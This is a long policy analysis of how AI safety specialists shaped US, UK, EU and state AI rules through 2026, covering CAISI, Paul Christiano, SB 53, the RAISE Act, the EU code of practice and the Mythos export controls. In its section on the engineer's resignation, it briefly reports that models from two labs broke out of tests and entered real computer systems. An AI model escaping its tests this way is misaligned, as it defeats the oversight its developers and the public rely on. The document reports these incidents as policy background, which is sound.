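- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ if its training data were mainly biological sequences
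- the results of safety tests on that model
- how they protected the model from theft
- any very large computing cluster they owned

Outside estimates put the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the order's main threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The threshold was also ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The order let the government learn about a dangerous model but gave it no authority to stop one.

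Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND helped draft the reporting provisions. Matheny had by then left the White House to run RAND, a think tank that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND's help with the drafting is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, because the provisions were technical and few people in government could have written them. Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI without RAND, since the companies had already made voluntary promises to him in July and his staff wanted to go further. But the order could easily have dealt only with discrimination, privacy and jobs, which take up much of its text.

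Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. There is no public evidence that a report under the order changed any company's decision.

Some of the order's contents survived elsewhere. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to define a frontier model. CAISI, which was supposed to carry out parts of the order, also narrowly survived. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that planned layoffs could end it, because most of its staff were still on probation.

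### Paul Christiano in government and at OpenAI

Christiano is the clearest example of a safety specialist in the federal government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop a standard method of training models with human feedback, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment to the new institute was official, VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity, and one source said managers had rushed him through the hiring process on the orders of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary. The report relied on two anonymous sources and named nobody who intended to leave, so it is unclear how widespread the opposition was. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists called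 Christiano "extremely qualified" for the institute's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kaushik also understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be nervous about testing for hypothetical dangers.

Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety the next month. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, particularly for abilities that mattered to national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. He was one of the few senior Biden appointees in AI who stayed when Trump took office. He also outlasted Collin Burns, whom the administration removed as CAISI's director within days.

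It is hard to name a government decision that he changed. CAISI's tests found some flaws that companies then fixed. Under a less skilled head of safety, CAISI would still have tested models, since the executive order and later the Trump administration both directed it to, but the tests would probably have been worse. Most of that work is secret, so he may have had more influence than outsiders can see.

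On 9 September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Sources disagree about whether he had left the government. In July, Transformer described him as CAISI's head of AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a senior technical adviser at CAISI and will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations. *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (Axios, 2026) refers to his government post in the past tense, as does the introduction to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November. Even if he is formally still an adviser, his recusal from model evaluations means he can no longer do the main work CAISI hired him for.

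Christiano explained the move in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought governments would have to coordinate, but that the companies could do a lot on their own. By November he sounded more worried, telling Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

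OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. Christiano is one member of the committee, and it may never use that power. CAISI never had the power to halt a release. A specialist who wanted to stop a dangerous release therefore had a better chance of doing so at a company than in the government that is supposed to supervise it.

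### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener and Bores could write bills and vote on them, which nobody at CAISI or UK AISI can do. Each got a law on catastrophic risk passed, and his state's governor decided how strong it would be.

Wiener's first attempt was SB 1047, the bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around similar ideas, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Wiener had given up a good deal to get there:

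- SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 makes them publish a safety framework and follow it.
- SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.
- SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits. An early version of SB 53 postponed these to 2030, and the final version dropped them.
- Under SB 1047, the largest fines would have been a share of the cost of training, starting at 10%. For a model that cost $100 million, this is $10 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

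Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but endorsed SB 53. The second bill was probably better designed and also required less of Anthropic, and either could explain the endorsement.

Bores has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir. He and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. In CBS News' *Alex Bores discusses his candidacy for Rep. Jerry Nadler's seat*, he said the act was about things that can go very wrong, such as AI helping to build a bioweapon or escaping human control. The act's first version, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

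Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after its sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, and gained the new state office to oversee developers.

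Without Wiener, California might still have passed a law later, because Newsom's own advisers had recommended most of its contents. But someone had to keep working on it after the veto, and no other legislator had done as much. Bores's influence in New York is harder to judge. Hochul accepted a bill modelled on California's, so another sponsor might have got something similar, but without Bores there might have been no New York bill for her to weaken. AI safety advocacy groups sponsored both of Wiener's bills, which shows that specialists can influence a law without holding a public post.

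SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both have inspired imitation. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring the outside audits that California dropped. Congress could still override state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules in court, but he cannot revoke a state law as he revoked Biden's order.

### How the two legislators fared in 2026

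Both men ran for Congress in 2026, and the AI industry treated Bores's race as a test. Leading the Future, an industry-funded campaign group, spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Pro-safety groups spent well over twice as much to help him. Micah Lasher beat him 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

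Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the result does not show that AI companies can end the career of anyone who regulates them. Lasher was always the favourite. He had worked for both the retiring congressman and Hochul, who both endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take instructions from the AI companies. Any lasting damage from the attacks was probably to other politicians' willingness to sponsor a safety bill, since few could expect $16 million or more from friendly groups.

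Wiener beat Connie Chan, a fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed, for the San Francisco House seat that Pelosi is giving up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). He led by 55.5% to 44.5% with 57% of ballots counted. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* reported that he promised in his victory statement to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence". His win shows that a politician can write the country's best-known AI safety law and still get elected in the city where much of the industry is based. It doesn't prove that regulating AI is popular, because voters heard much more about housing, health care and Israel than about AI.

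### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced models but says little about how. The Commission's AI Office asked independent experts to turn these requirements into a code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who sits on UK AISI's advisory board, chaired the group on technical measures. Rajkumar, the former British adviser, was one of his deputies. Matthias Samwald, a researcher in Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on company governance.

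These people were not officials and could not adopt the code themselves. They wrote several drafts, took comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners, and handed the result to the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety, applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains.

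The experts got loss of control included in the chapter as one of four risks that every signatory must examine. The other three are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The Act's preamble already mentioned control problems, so a code written by other people might well have included them too, but it would probably have been vaguer about what to do. The chapter requires companies to set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to have outsiders evaluate their models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The second exception may matter a great deal while there are so few evaluators.

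Signing the code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. Companies that refuse must show in some other way that they obey the Act, and the Commission has said it will check them more strictly (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*). xAI reportedly has only two or three safety staff, so its choice to sign the safety chapter alone suggests that signing it either adds little burden or is hard to avoid.

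On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. In one set, it asked developers about model safety and security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

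The Office has also started to explain what the chapter means in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. A developer must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. It must also give the people who do these jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning the jobs, which an inspector could use to find gaps in a lab's arrangements.

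The EU has kept the chapter so far. When it delayed its rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later, it left the duties of general-purpose model developers on schedule, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Enforcement may be harder to sustain. Trump has threatened Brussels with "a very big price" for fining Google under a different law, and a fine for breaking AI safety rules would presumably provoke him again. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape it for years.

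### What each kind of power achieved

| People | Power they held | Result | Probably without them? | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth, Leung and Irving | Test models, advise the prime minister | UK AISI, but no law | A weaker body | Still running |
| Former CSET and commission staff | Draft rules, coordinate agencies | 2022 chip controls | Narrower or later controls | Partly relaxed |
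| Matheny and RAND | Help draft | 2023 reporting rule | An order without it, quite possibly | Revoked |
| Christiano | Test models, advise | Better federal tests | Weaker tests | Recused from evaluations, or gone |
| Wiener | Write and vote on bills | SB 53, after a veto of SB 1047 | A later law | In force |
| Bores | Write and vote on bills | RAISE Act, much weakened | Uncertain | Starts 1 January 2027 |
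| Bengio and the other code experts | Draft | The EU safety chapter | A vaguer chapter | In use |

Specialists seem to have had the most influence, relative to their formal power, when they drafted policy. The chip controls, the reporting threshold and the European chapter all needed technical details that few other people could supply. But Sullivan already wanted a larger lead over China, Biden already wanted an order on AI, and the AI Act already required a code, so the specialists affected what these policies contained more than whether they existed.

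Testing has influenced policy less than the other methods safety-minded officials have used, even where the testers were excellent. UK AISI and CAISI can tell a minister that a model is dangerous, but the minister doesn't have to act. Testers have had more success with the labs, which fix many of the flaws testers report.

None of these people held a veto or anything close to one, but Newsom, Hochul and Trump did. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Hochul cut the RAISE Act's fines by nine-tenths, and Trump ended Biden's reporting rule. Policies that rested on a president's signature were the easiest to undo. Trump cancelled the reporting rule in a day and has bargained away parts of the chip controls, while the state laws and the AI Act are still in place.

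The record probably makes specialists look more effective than they are, because laws and institutes leave documents and interviews behind, while a proposal rejected in a meeting usually leaves nothing. The absence of a British AI bill is noticeable only because the government had announced one.

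## Who decided US policy on frontier models in 2026

The Trump administration made several important decisions about frontier models between April and November 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then and had Paul Christiano on its staff, so these months are a fair test of whether expertise inside government affects its decisions. Most accounts of who persuaded whom come from anonymous officials and executives, some of them talking about their rivals, so these accounts are less reliable than the texts of the decisions.

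### April: Mythos and the banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury and warned them about the hacking such models could make possible. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

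Bessent's technical information probably came from Anthropic. The company disclosed that day that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell has no doubt that the bank meeting resulted from those talks. UK AISI published its test results six days later, so Bessent acted before any government had released an evaluation.

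He also took his concerns to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who usually left AI policy to others. Although the government was then fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply-chain risk, Wiles and Bessent met Dario Amodei on 17 April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) cites an anonymous source as saying that the matter had gone up to Wiles because everyone was complaining. The administration was acting partly out of caution, but it also wanted wider access to Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

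Even David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March and often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, thought this warning was "more on the real side". *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his reasoning that models that write better code also find more bugs, and can combine several into an attack. Sacks did not need a government evaluator to reach this view, and hardly anyone in the administration seems to have disputed it.

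### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May in front of leaders of the main labs. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

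The rest of the account relies on anonymous sources. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks spoke to Trump between the previous evening and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One official said Sacks had "derailed it". He reportedly relayed a fear that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the opponents had allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

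The companies disagreed about the order. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs that knew most about advanced models, had indicated that they favoured its voluntary reviews, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). The heads of two competitors called the president to argue against the order. None of these accounts mentions a test result on either side.

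One objection did concern expertise. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. The draft order allowed the government up to 90 days with each model, and Frazier and Rozenshtein were unsure whether CAISI had the resources to review so many at once.

Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that cut the review from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* describes the earlier review as mandatory. That seems wrong, because Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a clause in the leaked draft that rules out compulsory licensing, and the final text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the same clause. The lobbying may have shortened the review, but the review was already voluntary.

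Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the tests and the system for early access. They must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department through NIST. But the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST when deciding which models the order covers. The order does not mention CAISI.

The government still relied on experts, since the NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but the tests cover only hacking. The order gives no agency the job of checking whether a model might escape its makers' control, a subject CAISI's head of AI safety had worked on for years. The order cites no evaluation. Its stated reason for acting is that advanced AI brings new national security considerations.

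### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime. Trump's order had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier, but the disclaimer applied only to the order's section on frontier models, and Commerce used separate powers.

Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, and a senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem", which makes him sound like the person in charge. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, in which Lutnick apparently mattered less. Both accounts depend heavily on anonymous or second-hand reports, and the official who praised Lutnick may have wanted to give him the credit.

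Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Axios does not describe the concerns. Amazon had early access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in important software, so its engineers may have known the model better than most officials did. Amazon had also invested heavily in Anthropic while developing competing models, so its motives are hard to guess.

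Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence. It also cites Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in on the White House's response to Mythos. The list includes Bessent, Lutnick, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the official who manages the president's paperwork, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

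Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who shared many of Sacks's views, pushed for terms that industry would prefer. Both models were available again by 1 July. CAISI's favourable findings on Anthropic's safeguards may have helped end the controls, even if its work did little to start them. Anthropic cited the findings, but neither Transformer nor Axios reports that the government did.

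By this point officials were also arguing about who should handle such cases. According to Axios's anonymous sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave, which meant the administration would lose more technical knowledge.

Much less is public about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited the model's release at first because the government asked it to, and the administration later approved it. According to Transformer, CAISI was again only peripherally involved. Transformer's article does not identify who made the request or what evidence they had. UK AISI had relevant evidence, since it had found flaws in the model. OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request if Commerce had just pulled a competitor's products.

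### The halt on publishing

In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

The instruction does not seem to be public. The Wall Street Journal reported in a headline on 9 June that the White House was reining in the testing unit as national security concerns grew, according to a 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Trump's executive order, signed a week before that report, creates a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities but does not forbid CAISI to publish.

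There is a reasonable case for removing dangerous details from reports before publishing them, but not for stopping publication altogether. A detailed report on what a model can attack might help a criminal choose which model to misuse, though this concern hardly applies to CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models.

Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a similar point in a letter to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He argued that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He supported the NSA's new role and asked only that CAISI publish where possible. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, suggests an exception for foreign models, but in November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

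### Gold Eagle

Trump's June order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can fix them, so the programme is supposed to confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. Participation is voluntary, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* predicts an early focus on banks and other financial institutions.

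The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run the programme with industry, and the White House's announcement credits all three (EIN Presswire, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*). CAISI has no announced role because the June order's list of agencies for the job omits all of NIST, including CAISI.

Gold Eagle repairs software and CAISI tests models, so leaving out CAISI is defensible. Leaving out NIST is stranger, because it maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a federal catalogue of software flaws. In May, a technology industry source had already asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in this area. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest the Treasury got the job because of Bessent's large role in AI policy after Mythos.

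According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle's daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. A shared list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power stations would be very valuable to a hacker. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, which would mean that a company the Pentagon considered a supply-chain risk was supplying information to a programme the Pentagon helps run.

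The labs were also more visibly involved than CAISI in the next step, a voluntary testing framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others met officials at the White House on 4 August and agreed to the framework. Transformer had said in July that CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role in it, but outsiders cannot check this because the text is secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to release the text, arguing that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

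### The engineer's resignation

The Associated Press wrote in November that Trump made "a series of policy changes" after a relatively unknown Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about AI. The article does not name the engineer, but he is almost certainly Jacob Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, MPR News, 2026) reported that his posts on 8 September reached more than 100 million people overnight, that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and that Bernie Sanders promised a bill.

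The main events came in this order:

- **Summer:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems.
- **8 September:** Coxon resigned.
- **12 September:** Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Musk agreed.
- **14 September:** Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax.
- **29 September:** Trump and the companies announced a voluntary accord.
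- **4 October:** Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy.

This sequence does not show that Coxon caused the later decisions. Trump's first major statement after the resignation went against what Coxon wanted. The summer's incidents had already alarmed people, and opposition to data centres was a problem for Republicans before the midterms. KUNR's report on the new task force mentions warnings from technology leaders as background but does not mention Coxon.

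The idea behind the accord also predated the resignation. In August Sacks mocked a proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He preferred a system like the film industry's ratings, which he thought had kept the government from intervening more heavily, and said Musk agreed. According to one anonymous source in Gold (2026), *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, the accord itself began with Zuckerberg, who started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

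Coxon may still have made it harder for the White House to do nothing. If so, he did so by leaving the industry and addressing the public, not by advising anyone in government. An official's account of a meeting in which his posts changed someone's mind would be better evidence.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* lists four things it asks of each company:

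- an outside auditor to assess whether its systems for controlling and monitoring AI work as intended
- an independent committee of its board to receive the auditors' reports
- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, so that they do not hack other systems
- an internal team to check that all of this is working

These requests address loss of control more directly than anything in the June order does. Somebody had evidently learned from the summer's incidents. But the auditors will report to company boards, as Zuckerberg told reporters. The accord gives government experts no role in this, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

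The guests at the White House lunch on 29 September included Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bessent and Vice President JD Vance also attended, according to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The executives disagreed about the danger. Amodei had asked for a slowdown, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI. Trump could find an expert to support almost any policy. Earlier that day he had promised not to limit AI's development. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police safety.

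Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, leads the Super Intelligence Force. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was a federal prosecutor in New York. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

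None of the four is a safety specialist, but they have useful powers. Clayton can see intelligence on foreign AI projects, and Kupor could make it easier for agencies to hire technical staff. Trump asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs, to study the risks.

### Was expertise ignored, or did it arrive another way?

The table compares the decisions. A dagger (†) marks anything that rests mainly on anonymous sources.

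| Decision | Who had technical knowledge | Who advised or lobbied | Who decided | Evidence cited in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to Mythos | Anthropic, UK AISI, later CAISI† | Bessent, Amodei | Bessent, Powell, Wiles | The model's hacking ability |
| 2 June order | NSA, CISA, CAISI, the labs | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg against an earlier draft† | Trump | No test results |
| Export controls | Anthropic, CAISI†, probably Amazon | Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, business leaders† | Lutnick signed | Hacking ability |
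| Lifting the controls | Anthropic, CAISI | Bessent, Wiles, Baasch† | Commerce | CAISI's tests, cited by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, UK AISI | Unclear | The administration | None found |
| Publication halt | CAISI | Unclear | Apparently the White House | None found |
| Gold Eagle | CISA, NSA, the companies | Bessent, probably | Trump, in the June order | No test results |
| Accord | The companies | Zuckerberg† | Trump and the companies | No test results |

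The government may have had expertise and ignored it. The export controls are the strongest evidence for this, because CAISI had tested the model and its director was in Washington, but senior officials apparently decided without him. The publication halt also supports this reading. However, a briefing could have influenced the decisions without reporters learning of it, and Transformer writes only that the tests "seem" to have mattered little.

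Expertise may instead have reached the president's circle by other routes. The events of April support this reading. Anthropic was discussing Mythos's abilities with the government before it announced the model, and the Treasury warned the banks on the day of the announcement. The bank executives received this technical knowledge rather than supplying it, but the danger to their industry helps explain why the Treasury secretary took charge and why Wiles listened to him.

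Both readings are partly right, but about different kinds of knowledge. Information about hacking reached policymakers because hacking threatened banks, and the Treasury secretary looks after banks. No industry has a similar reason to call the Treasury about a model whose aims are slightly wrong. Only CAISI and a few lab leaders spoke in Washington for people worried about loss of control until the summer's break-outs turned it into a hacking problem.

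Companies also have interests that can affect what they tell officials. Anthropic knew more about Mythos than anyone else, but it was trying to repair its relations with the government. Musk and Zuckerberg, who lobbied against the May order, own labs whose models the government would have reviewed. An official who hears from both sides still needs someone with no stake in the answer to explain which technical claims are true. CAISI could have done this, but the accounts of the May phone calls do not mention anyone asking it to.

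### Closeness to the White House

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to answer informally to a White House office. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department.

Some people see this as an opportunity for CAISI, because closeness to Trump could bring it prominence and perhaps money. The events of 2026 support this view, since influence that year depended on access to the president, Wiles or Bessent, and CAISI had little. The example of UK AISI, which has close links to the prime minister, also supports it.

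Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also objects to treating model safety mainly as a national security matter. He thinks this encourages secrecy and draws attention away from harm to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

CAISI had little independence even when it was far from power. The White House had reportedly removed one director within days and stopped the centre's publications while CAISI was still reporting only to Commerce. Moving closer to power might therefore increase its influence with only a modest loss of independence.

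The informality is more worrying than the closeness, because there may be no record if a White House aide phones an evaluator and asks them to change a conclusion. Publishing CAISI's reports would offer some protection by letting outside researchers question a conclusion that did not match the test results. UK AISI works closely with ministers and still publishes many of its findings. CAISI has been asked to move closer to the White House while its reports are still halted, which is much worse.

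Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The House Science Committee's bill would commission a study of the move, and members have discussed the departments of Energy, State and War (formerly Defense) as alternatives, according to Transformer's sources. One reason is that Commerce's job of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. The Energy Department has weapons scientists and supercomputers, but the president can fire its secretary at will, as he can the commerce secretary.

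The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's standards for testing frontier models. This check would not depend on which part of government houses CAISI. The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not take money from the developers of those models. But they depend on the Pentagon for contracts, so they would be better protected from pressure by the labs than from pressure by the government.
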